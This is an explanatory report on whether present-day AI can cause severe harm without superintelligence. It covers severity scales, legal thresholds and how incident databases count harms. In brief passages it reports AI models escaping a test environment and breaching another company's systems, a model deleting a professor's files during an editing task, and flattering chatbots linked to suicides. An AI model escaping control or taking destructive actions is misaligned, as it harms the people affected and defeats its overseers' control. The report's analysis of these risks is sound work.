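# How severe the harms of AI can be without superintelligence

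## The claim that AI can do severe harm without superintelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do things people ordinarily do by thinking, such as translating a letter, recognising a face or writing a program. Much of the debate about its dangers concerns superintelligence, a possible future AI far more capable than any human, and whether people could control it. A more modest claim is that the AI people use already, or will use within a few years, can do severe harm, either directly or through competition between its developers and the power it gives to whoever controls it. This claim is conditional, so people can accept it whether they expect superintelligence next year or never.

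An early statement of the claim is *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published in March 2023, a day before the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Marcus thought that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, had little to do with superintelligence. He worried about "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable software that is very widely used and has access to the outside world. He argued that power matters most and often comes down to access, since even one fool with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world.

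### Present-day AI, AGI and superintelligence

Present-day AI covers the systems in use at the end of 2026 and those that need only ordinary engineering to reach users within a few years. The linguist Emily M. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, because people apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match photographs of a face or generate text. Any claim about harm therefore has to name the kind of system it concerns, since a wrongful arrest that began with a face-matching program is no evidence about what a chatbot can do for a terrorist.

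Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people, though definitions differ. OpenAI defines it as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, defines it as AI that matches human experts at basically any cognitive task, excluding physical work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. This is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, as quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025).

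Musser (2026) points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that these definitions involve two separate scales, how many things a system can do and how well it does them. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. So a program that beats every living person at one dangerous skill is still not a superintelligence, and a harm that needs only such a program counts as harm without superintelligence.

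People disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had achieved AGI, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. The disagreement matters little here because this report defines present-day AI by date rather than ability, so Astra's harms count as harms of present-day AI even if Astra is an AGI.

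By December 2026 public models can do long stretches of technical work, above all where a computer can check the answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes about half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Both trends were visible early in the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a jump in the longest measured horizon on software tasks from about five hours to about 12, between two models released two and a half months apart, but the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6%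 on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on a test of operating computer software. It is also the first model OpenAI has rated "critical" for cybersecurity, which means it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). Models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Everyday work is also messier than benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times those that models handle inside OpenAI and 41 times those they handle inside Google, according to *The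 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026).

### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that AI is already dangerous can mean any of three things. The mildest is that present-day AI gravely harms some people, by contributing to a death or lasting injury or by depriving someone of their livelihood, liberty or rights. A stronger version is that AI could cause a catastrophe in the risk manager's sense, an event that exceeds a stated threshold of deaths, financial loss or damage to institutions. Laws and rating scales set this threshold at different levels, which the next section compares. The strongest version is that AI could damage a whole civilisation.

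Evidence that AI harms individuals does not establish that it endangers civilisation. A thousand wrongful arrests, though unjust, do not add up to a collapse unless something connects them or makes the harm grow. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* mentions translators whose job market AI has upended and several suicides in which a flattering chatbot may have played a significant part. It concedes that none of this is yet on the scale of a catastrophe, but adds that there are plenty of scenarios in which the damage could scale up. That may be true, but the claim needs an argument that identifies a mechanism, such as a pathogen that copies itself or a flaw in software that millions of machines share.

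The versions of the claim also do not simply run from weaker to stronger, because harm can be large in total without being grave for any one person. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) thinks it entirely plausible that unreliable AI will do a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people. With 300 million victims, that is a little over three dollars each. The total might pass a threshold set in money, though nobody would have suffered a grave harm.

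Nearly all the leading writers on the subject accept that AI already harms individuals, but they disagree beyond that. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute argue that wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and wage theft are the real threat, and that talk of extinction is hype. Bender had not softened her position by September 2026, when she and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru wrote *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review. They objected even to the phrase "rogue model", arguing that it shifts responsibility from a company to its product.

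In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on joint work with Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan expects AI's effects to take decades because people and organisations adopt it slowly. The two computer scientists advise worrying about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence" and building resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

Others think much worse harm is possible. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in *Noema*, Blake Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think that flawed AI could contribute to the deaths of many people, potentially millions, for instance inside an automated nuclear strike system. They consider extinction caused by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely, partly because AI depends on people for electricity and chips. Marcus thinks AI might even threaten civilisation, since terrorists with help from language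 models might set off a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than covid-19. He gives no probability but insists that it is not zero.

Carlini orders these harms by how capable a model would have to be to cause them, from phishing to human extinction. Bengio takes the whole range seriously, including present violations of human rights, misuse, concentrated power and loss of control over a superintelligence. Near its end, alongside the expert estimates, this report covers the dispute over whether attention to one end of the range comes at the expense of the other.

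### The argument in four premises

Whichever strength one has in mind, the argument has the same shape:

1. Present-day AI has the capability that the harm requires.
2. AI makes a causal difference: without it the harm would be less likely, or smaller, or would not happen.
3. The harm passes a stated threshold.
4. No step on the way to the harm needs superintelligence.

All four conditions have to be true of the same case. A writer can easily take the capability from a test score, the causal difference from a fraud case and the death toll from past pandemics, and produce a frightening paragraph that doesn't support the claim.

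In general, the less intelligence a harm requires, the more the argument depends on showing that the harm would not have happened without AI. Richards and colleagues illustrate their nuclear example with the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which simply follows a set of conditions stored on a tape. Any computer could do that, so the capability premise is trivially true, but the example doesn't show what AI adds. A defender has to reply that AI makes people more willing to automate such decisions or makes the machine fail in new ways, and either reply needs evidence.

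Capability is the main question in the sections on harm to individuals, on war, and on cyberattacks and biological weapons. A separate section covers causal difference in terms of marginal risk, which is the harm expected with AI minus the harm expected without it. The section on severity gives the thresholds, and the one on jobs and public information covers whether many small harms can pass them together. The requirement that no step needs superintelligence applies throughout, but it matters most in the sections on competition and on the concentration of power, where a scenario about the near future can easily start to assume superintelligence halfway through.

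### Taking superintelligence out of the story

A harm is independent of superintelligence if it could happen even if nobody ever builds a superintelligent system. One can test a scenario by replacing any superintelligent system at each step with a present-day system, or a person using one, and checking whether the harm still follows.

In a voice-cloning fraud, a criminal copies a young woman's voice from recordings online, telephones her mother with a story about an accident, and asks for money. The software only has to imitate a voice, so the harm doesn't depend on superintelligence. Better and cheaper models let criminals reach more victims. Carlini makes this point about phishing messages tailored to one person. The research for such a message takes a human attacker hours or days, but might take a model minutes or hours at a tiny fraction of the cost.

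An engineered pandemic aided by a chatbot is harder to judge. A person supplies the intent and does the laboratory work, and the chatbot supplies expertise the person lacks. The case may pass the test because the scale of the disaster comes from the pathogen, which spreads by itself once released, and not from the chatbot's intelligence. Whether it does pass depends on how much help the person needs, and Transformer and Carlini disagree about that. Transformer starts from a motivated expert with a powerful biological model and concludes that narrow skill is enough. Carlini puts help with a bioweapon among the dangers that arrive only when models dominate humans at basically every task, which is superintelligence or something very near it.

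They may have different attackers in mind. An expert needs a specialised tool, whereas a novice would need something closer to a whole team of experts. Carlini's ranking, from March 2025, is also dated. The same essay treats finding unknown flaws in Linux, a very widely used operating system, as a sign of a "somewhat superhuman" attacker, but eighteen months later OpenAI rated Astra as potentially able to do similar work. So the pandemic case supports the claim under one assumption about the attacker but not under another, and only evidence about how much models help in a laboratory can decide between them.

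The remaining case is an AI that seizes control of a state. On the public evidence, a present-day model could not do this in the way people usually describe, by forming its own plan, outwitting the army, the courts and the security services, and defeating everyone who tries to switch it off. Brookings argues more generally that when a narrow system pursues the wrong goal, the consequences may be dire but stay within its domain. That argument was more reassuring in July 2025 than it is now, because AI systems have become less narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Holding a country would still be far harder than breaking into a company.

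The conclusion is different if a human faction leads the takeover. It could use software to watch its opponents and to replace officials who might refuse an order. None of this needs superintelligence. Carlini worries about something like this, since an "AI employee" never pushes back against an unethical request. In this version, though, people seize the state and AI is their tool.

The test does not settle one case that falls between the two versions. Bengio points out that a single trained system as good as the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, working without a break. No one copy would be a superintelligence, but whether the whole workforce would be one depends partly on how superintelligence is defined.

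### When people only expect superintelligence

A harm that doesn't require a superintelligence to exist can still depend on people expecting one. Suppose two companies each believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will take the entire market. Both cut short their safety testing to save time, and one of them releases an ordinary system that does serious damage. The damage would happen even if superintelligence were impossible, because the companies rushed only because they believed it could be built.

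Such beliefs already influence where a great deal of money goes. Transformer observes that the prospect of AGI justifies the huge valuations of AI companies and the huge investment in them, and Musser writes that the term "AGI" has steered trillions of dollars. Bengio writes that states face a similar pressure, since many in the West want to go faster for fear that China will leap ahead, and the Chinese government has the same fear about the United States.

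The two kinds of independence differ in what would stop the harm. If everyone became convinced that superintelligence was impossible, the criminal with the cloned voice would carry on as before. The two companies would lose one reason to hurry but keep the ordinary ones, such as customers and profits. How much of the hurry those ordinary reasons explain is an empirical question. Doubt about superintelligence is therefore not a reason to ignore the race as long as the investors and governments behind it do not share that doubt.

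## What makes a harm severe or catastrophic

For the argument to hold, a harm must pass a stated threshold, but people set that threshold at very different levels. Under California's law on advanced AI, a single incident that causes 51 deaths can count as a catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, has in mind something like several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. Two people could therefore agree about everything AI will do in the next five years and still disagree about whether any of it will be catastrophic.

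### The dimensions of severity

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. The most obvious dimension is the number of people affected, but this is hard to count because one harm can lead to others. Chin gives the example of automation that causes mass unemployment, which then causes political instability. The people who lose their jobs should be counted, but it is less clear whether to count someone hurt in a riot two years later. Including that person increases the estimated harm but weakens the claim that automation caused all of it.

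Depth is how much each affected person loses. A leaked email address and a leaked medical record are both breaches of privacy, but someone might lose a job over the medical record. Depth also depends on the victim's circumstances. For example, a week in jail after a false face match is worse for someone whose employer won't hold their job.

A harm is reversible if someone can undo it. A bank can refund stolen money and a hospital can restore its files from a backup, but nobody can bring back the dead. Many harms are partly reversible. For example, a court can clear a wrongly convicted man's name but can't return his years in prison. Irreversible harm is worse partly because it lasts and because people lose the chance to correct their mistake. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives irreversible harm special weight. Companies that sign it must report a serious and irreversible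 disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, but have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The same code lists "high velocity" among the features of the risks it covers, as Chin notes. Speed matters because it determines how much of the harm people can prevent once they notice it. Somebody will probably switch off faulty trading software that loses money over a month, but nobody can do so in time if it loses the same sum in a minute. Slow harm, on the other hand, may never prompt anyone to declare an emergency.

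It also matters who bears the harm, even when the number of victims is the same. A company that loses its own money on a bad AI system chose to take that risk. When the losses fall on strangers, who neither chose the risk nor stood to profit from it, they are an externality, and the company has less reason to prevent them.

### A scale with five levels

The most detailed attempt to combine these dimensions comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. They needed a common scale on which the experts could place 24 different risks, and their probabilities appear near the end of this report. The researchers adapted a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and a severity scale by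 Simon Mylius. The result has ten columns, three of which are shortened here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
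| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The other columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, discrimination, human rights and privacy, and there is no column for speed. Number and depth are factors in all of these columns, and reversibility is a factor in some. The environmental column, for example, separates reversible damage from the extinction of species.

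The labels don't quite match ordinary speech. One death is only "substantial" on the scale, although most people would call any death a severe harm. The "severe" level also runs from about a hundred deaths to a million, so a factory explosion and a major war can both be rated severe. When a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that any type reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey. A disaster that is severe for eight types of harm therefore gets the same rating as one that is severe for only one.

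In the money column, "severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They originally started "catastrophic" at $10 billion, but realised in pilot testing that some risks already cause more damage than that every year. They raised the threshold to $100 billion, partly to match earlier work on global catastrophes, and left the "severe" level unchanged. A $50 billion loss is most naturally called severe, since they deliberately moved the catastrophic threshold above it.

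An estimate of the yearly cost of cybercrime prompted the change, which shows how much the choice of threshold affects what counts as a catastrophe. Under the old threshold, cybercrime would already amount to a catastrophe every year, at least in financial terms, and a writer could say so without any new evidence about AI.

### Thresholds in law

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident, and the model has to do one of three things:

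- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 200 people one at a time, the deaths would therefore not count, even if they were foreseeable. Developers must still report some much smaller harms, including any death or bodily injury that results from losing control of a frontier model.

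The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally defined "critical harm" as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages, and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) replaced this definition with California's thresholds and single-incident rule. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California had also considered a threshold of 100 victims in an earlier draft, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Both states settled on 50, which suggests that the number is a convention rather than a finding about where catastrophes begin.

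The EU's AI Act defines its two main categories of harm without numbers. One of them, a "serious incident", is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (current text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). DLA Piper (2025) points out that many of the terms are undefined or vague. For example, it is unclear when disruption to a power grid would count as "irreversible", since engineers can rebuild almost any grid eventually. The European Commission is seeking to align its draft guidance on reporting these incidents with the reporting framework of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies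 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*).

"Systemic risk" in the same Act is about breadth. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A face-matching program could cause a serious incident but not a systemic risk in this sense, because it isn't a general-purpose model.

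None of these laws helps much in judging harm in war. The EU's Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the two American laws exclude lawful activity of the federal government. An AI-guided strike that killed 500 civilians could fall outside all three.

To see how much the standards differ, suppose a frontier model escapes its developer's control and breaks into a region's hospital computers. Sixty patients die, nobody else is seriously hurt, the financial loss is $300 million, and the hospitals are working normally a month later.

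| Standard | What decides the case | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of Saeri and colleagues | 60 deaths is level 3, but $300 million is level 4, and the higher level counts | Severe |
| California's SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths in a single incident | Catastrophic, if the risk was foreseeable |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Fewer than 100 victims and under $1 billion | Not a critical harm |
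| EU "serious incident" | One death is enough | Serious incident |
| EU "systemic risk" | A class of risk, not of event | Evidence of systemic risk, if the cause lies in abilities specific to the most advanced models |
| Chin | Far fewer than several million deaths | Not catastrophic |

The standards differ largely because they have different purposes. A legislature wants developers to plan for accidents long before one could kill a million people. A survey that ranks 24 risks needs a top level that most of them will not reach, so that the ranking is useful.

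### One disaster or a thousand separate deaths

Suppose that AI contributes to 1,000 deaths in a year, either all on one night in one city or one at a time across forty countries. MIT also runs a tracker of AI incidents with a similar five-level scale, described in its *Harm Taxonomy*. If the tracker used the same bands for deaths, the deaths in one city would be one severe incident, while the scattered deaths would be 1,000 substantial ones. *Harm Taxonomy* notes that rating incidents one by one misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. Saeri and colleagues asked about the harm from each risk over five years, so the scattered deaths could add up to "severe" on their survey. Under California's law, only the deaths in one city could count. The earlier draft of that law covered "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which might have included some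 of the scattered deaths if they had a common source.

People who die separately do not seem to matter less than people who die in one disaster, since each of them loses as much. A disaster can also overwhelm hospitals or empty a town, but one can count that harm directly without discounting the scattered deaths. Scattered deaths may even be a worse sign for the future, because a disaster usually leads to an investigation, while a steady toll may continue the next year. The best argument for the single-incident rule is that regulators can date an incident and trace it to one developer much more easily than they can trace a trend.

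### A hundred dollars from a billion people

If a criminal uses AI to take $100 from each of a billion people, the total is $100 billion, which just reaches the catastrophic level. Each individual loss is well within the negligible range on the same scale. As in Carlini's smaller example, the question is whether a large total can make up for how little each victim loses.

An average loss of $100 doesn't show how badly a theft hurts each victim. A well-paid engineer would find the loss annoying, but for someone living on three dollars a day it is more than a month's income. If even a tenth of the victims are that poor, the theft has done grave harm to 100 million people. If none of them are, it is still a huge crime, but it ruins nobody and banks could in principle refund the money. Both thefts are catastrophic by the total amount stolen, but that label doesn't capture the difference in harm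 to the victims.

How the law treats the theft again depends on how events are divided up. The loss would be a hundred times California's threshold if an unsupervised frontier model ran the whole theft as one operation, but a billion unrelated frauds would each fall below it. The EU Act's category of "widespread infringement" suits the case better. It includes an unlawful practice by one operator that harms people's collective interests in at least three member states at once, with no minimum loss for each victim.

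### Losing elections without losing lives

Suppose that a government uses AI to monitor its opponents and rig the vote count, and that the country never holds another free election. California's and New York's definitions do not cover this, because it involves no deaths, serious injuries or property losses. Under the EU's Act it could be a serious incident, because the Act counts breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. On the five-level scale, an authoritarian takeover is "severe" and authoritarian lock-in is "catastrophic".

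Lock-in differs from a takeover mainly in how long it lasts. That distinction seems right, since a country that gets its elections back after five years has suffered much less than one that never does. A lasting loss of elections also removes the usual way to correct other harms, because voters can't dismiss a government that mistreats them. But defining the top level by duration makes it very hard to apply at the time, because a dictatorship that will last five years looks much like one that will last fifty when it begins.

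### Whether one scale can rank them all

These cases raise the objection that deaths, money and lost freedom are different kinds of loss, and putting them in the same row implies that they are equally bad. The implied exchange rates are odd. The "severe" level starts at 100 deaths or $100 million, which works out to $1 million per death. The "catastrophic" level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is only $100,000 per death. California's law pairs 50 victims with $1 billion, or $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured. Nobody proposed these figures as the price of a life, but anyone who uses the thresholds to compare a massacre with a market crash relies on something like them.

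Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors at each level "might not be equivalent", and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths instead of 1 million. They also suspect that some experts concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to picture or quantify, and they warn that small changes to the anchors could change which risks pass the survey's 10% mark for a catastrophe.

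They reply that they needed a common scale to compare such different harms. Governments and companies have limited money and attention, and Saeri and colleagues note that ranking risks is standard guidance in risk management. An official who funds hospital security before election security has ranked the two even if she never writes the ranking down, and a written scale at least lets other people dispute the ranking.

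This is a good reason to have a scale, but it doesn't show that this scale's anchors are right. Saeri and colleagues propose a separate expert study to settle them. Until someone does that study, comparisons within a column are fairly safe, since a million deaths are worse than a thousand, but comparisons across columns are only as reliable as the anchors that equate one kind of harm with another. A claim that AI could cause a catastrophe should therefore specify whether it means deaths, financial losses or the end of free elections.

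## When a harm is caused by AI, and how such harms are counted

A severe harm can involve AI even if AI made no difference to it. The argument's second premise requires that AI did make a difference, but most records of AI harm only establish that AI was involved. Anyone who uses these records as evidence has to estimate how much of the recorded harm would have happened anyway and how much harm went unrecorded.

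### Four ways AI can be connected to a harm

AI can be involved in a harm without causing it. OpenAI's internal systems reportedly flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) treats the AI in this case as a possible means of detection outside the causal chain. An alert might have prevented the attack, in which case the company's silence, rather than the chatbot, would be a cause.

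AI contributes to a harm when it does some of the work that leads to the harm. A man in Britain used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. ChatGPT helped him, but people forged such documents long before chatbots existed, so he might have managed without it.

AI is necessary for a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The same monitor lists a law professor whose lecture notes Anthropic's model Claude deleted during a routine editing task. Without Claude the notes would have stayed where they were. The deletion also required someone to give Claude access to the files, so AI can be necessary for a harm without being its only cause. (The professor got his notes back.)

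Often one can show only that AI made a harm more likely. Suppose 10 in 10,000 people who get a fraudulent call in a stranger's voice lose money, compared with 30 in 10,000 who get one in a cloned voice. If the two groups are otherwise alike, voice cloning has tripled the risk and added 20 victims, but nobody can say which of the 30 would have been safe without it. Gomez and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested reporting rules on ten cases. For harms that build up over many interactions, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, they found that nobody can answer the question "would this have happened but for the AI?" about a single conversation.

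Harms that have not happened yet can also be counted only as probabilities. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) borrow a method from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors trace each path from a system's abilities to a harm and estimate how likely and how bad the outcome is. Because AI has little accident history, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend wide bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities.

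The second premise requires that AI was necessary for the harm or made it more likely. The main databases have looser criteria. The AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system "is implicated", and the OECD's monitor accepts harms to which AI "directly or indirectly leads". These criteria are sensible for collecting cases, since editors can rarely establish more from a news story, but they mean that an entry doesn't prove AI caused the harm.

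### Marginal risk, gross harm and net harm

Estimating marginal risk requires comparing the world with AI to a world without it, which nobody can observe, so every estimate depends on assumptions. In an invented example, criminals use AI in frauds that cost their victims $1 billion, but 70% of those losses would have occurred anyway because the criminals would have written the messages or faked the voices themselves. AI's marginal share is the remaining 30%, or $300 million. If the $1 billion covers only reported losses, and victims report only a fifth of what they lose, the total is $5 billion and AI's 30% share is $1.5 billion.

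In general, AI's share is L × (1 − a) ÷ r, where L is the recorded loss, a is the fraction that would have occurred anyway, and r is the fraction that victims report. Each step needs its own assumptions:

| Step | Estimate | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Add up recorded losses from frauds that used AI | $1 billion | Investigators can tell which frauds used AI, and victims state their losses accurately |
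| Remove the 70% that would have occurred anyway | $300 million | Someone has a sound estimate of what the same criminals would have stolen without AI, including from other victims |
| Divide by the fifth that victims report | $1.5 billion | The fifth is a share of money, not of victims, and AI made as much difference to unreported frauds as to reported ones |

The result is very sensitive to these numbers. If 90% of the losses would have occurred anyway, the last figure falls to $500 million, and if only half would have, it rises to $2.5 billion. The reporting rate matters just as much. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Dividing the $300 million by that rate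 gives $6.25 billion. But the rate comes from surveys done between 2005 and 2017, and it measures the share of victims who complain, not the share of losses reported. If people who lose more are more likely to complain, this calculation exaggerates the loss.

So far the example counts only gross harm, which is the harm AI adds before subtracting any harm it prevents. If banks also use AI to detect fraud, and this saves their customers $2 billion, then AI reduces fraud losses by $500 million overall, even though criminals' use of it still costs people $1.5 billion. Which figure matters depends on the question. A government considering restrictions on voice cloning needs to know how much harm voice cloning adds, and the banks' savings matter only if the restrictions would also hamper their software. The net figure shows whether AI as a whole has made fraud worse.

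Counting only net harm can also obscure who gains and who loses. The customers whose money the banks saved are mostly different people from those the criminals robbed, so a net benefit doesn't compensate the victims.

### How the databases collect and rate cases

The AI Incident Database relies on submissions, most of them news articles, which human editors check and group into incidents. The newest entry listed in *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* in September 2026 was number 1697. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database earlier that year, only 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so its contents depend partly on what those people happen to read.

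The OECD's monitor is almost fully automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models classify the event as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated. Another model adds details such as the type and severity of harm. By December 1, 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,533 incidents and hazards.

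That total includes entries that are not harms. Of the 14,530 entries that Mengesha and colleagues found in the monitor, 5,312 (37%) were hazards. The hazards dated December 1 include a plan to launch a data centre into orbit and a former OpenAI researcher's warning that superintelligence could wipe up to $500 trillion off asset values. Another entry from that day, which the monitor labels an incident, combines real cyberattacks on Canadian government services with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network.

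The choice of database can greatly change a count. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, an October 2026 study of harm and credible risks of harm to children, drew on the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database and a third repository, AIAAIC. Of its 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database.

MIT's incident tracker doesn't collect cases of its own. It runs reports from the AI Incident Database through a language model, which classifies each incident and rates its severity. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, so adding its total to the database's would count the same events twice. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, break down an export from June 2026, when the tracker had 1,498 incidents:

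| Type of risk | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 |
| Misinformation | 196 |
| Privacy and security | 112 |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 |

The last row is small partly because a database of single events misses diffuse harms such as job losses.

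Severity is harder to summarise because the tracker rates each incident separately for every type of harm, so one incident can appear at several levels. An older sample, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, gives each incident a single overall rating on a different scale. Human annotators from CSET, the Georgetown think tank, rated 46 of its 99 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and found the other 16 unclear. The sample is too small and too old to represent today's incidents, but it shows why a database's total should not be read as a count of disasters.

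A language model's rating also doesn't settle how severe an incident was. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two experts independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity scored only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models came at least as close to the experts' eventual consensus as the experts had come to each other. This supports automating the ratings but doesn't make them reliable, because people themselves struggle to judge severity from incomplete press reports.

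The scale can also miss serious harms. Gomez and colleagues found that psychological distress and loss of dignity did not fit its descriptions, and that a case rated level 3 for several types of harm never reached level 4, because the scale has no way to add them up. MIT has since extended the tracker from ten types of harm to 13, including psychological harm, which partly fixes the first problem, but the scale still cannot add up different types of harm.

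### Why a count can rise while AI gets safer

Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed 2024's by October. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that growing media scrutiny explains part of the rise. Mengesha and colleagues separate three factors that a raw count combines: how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often each use leads to harm. Of these, only the rate of harm per use shows whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use.

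The number of crashes involving driverless cars can rise even as the crash rate falls. Companies reported 537 crashes involving automated driving systems to the American road safety regulator in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million over the same period, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The crash figures come from mandatory reports, but the mileage is extrapolated from industry figures, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction.

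The total number of people harmed can rise even as each use becomes safer. If a product becomes 40% safer per use and people use it three times as much, its victims increase by 80%. A regulator deciding how many investigators to hire should look at the total, while an engineer checking whether a safety feature works should look at the rate per use.

The OECD's monitor makes a different correction by measuring incidents as a share of all AI news, and that share is falling. This allows for growing press interest in AI, but it doesn't measure harm per use either. More articles about AI stocks would lower the share even if AI caused just as much harm.

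### Why a low count can hide a great deal of harm

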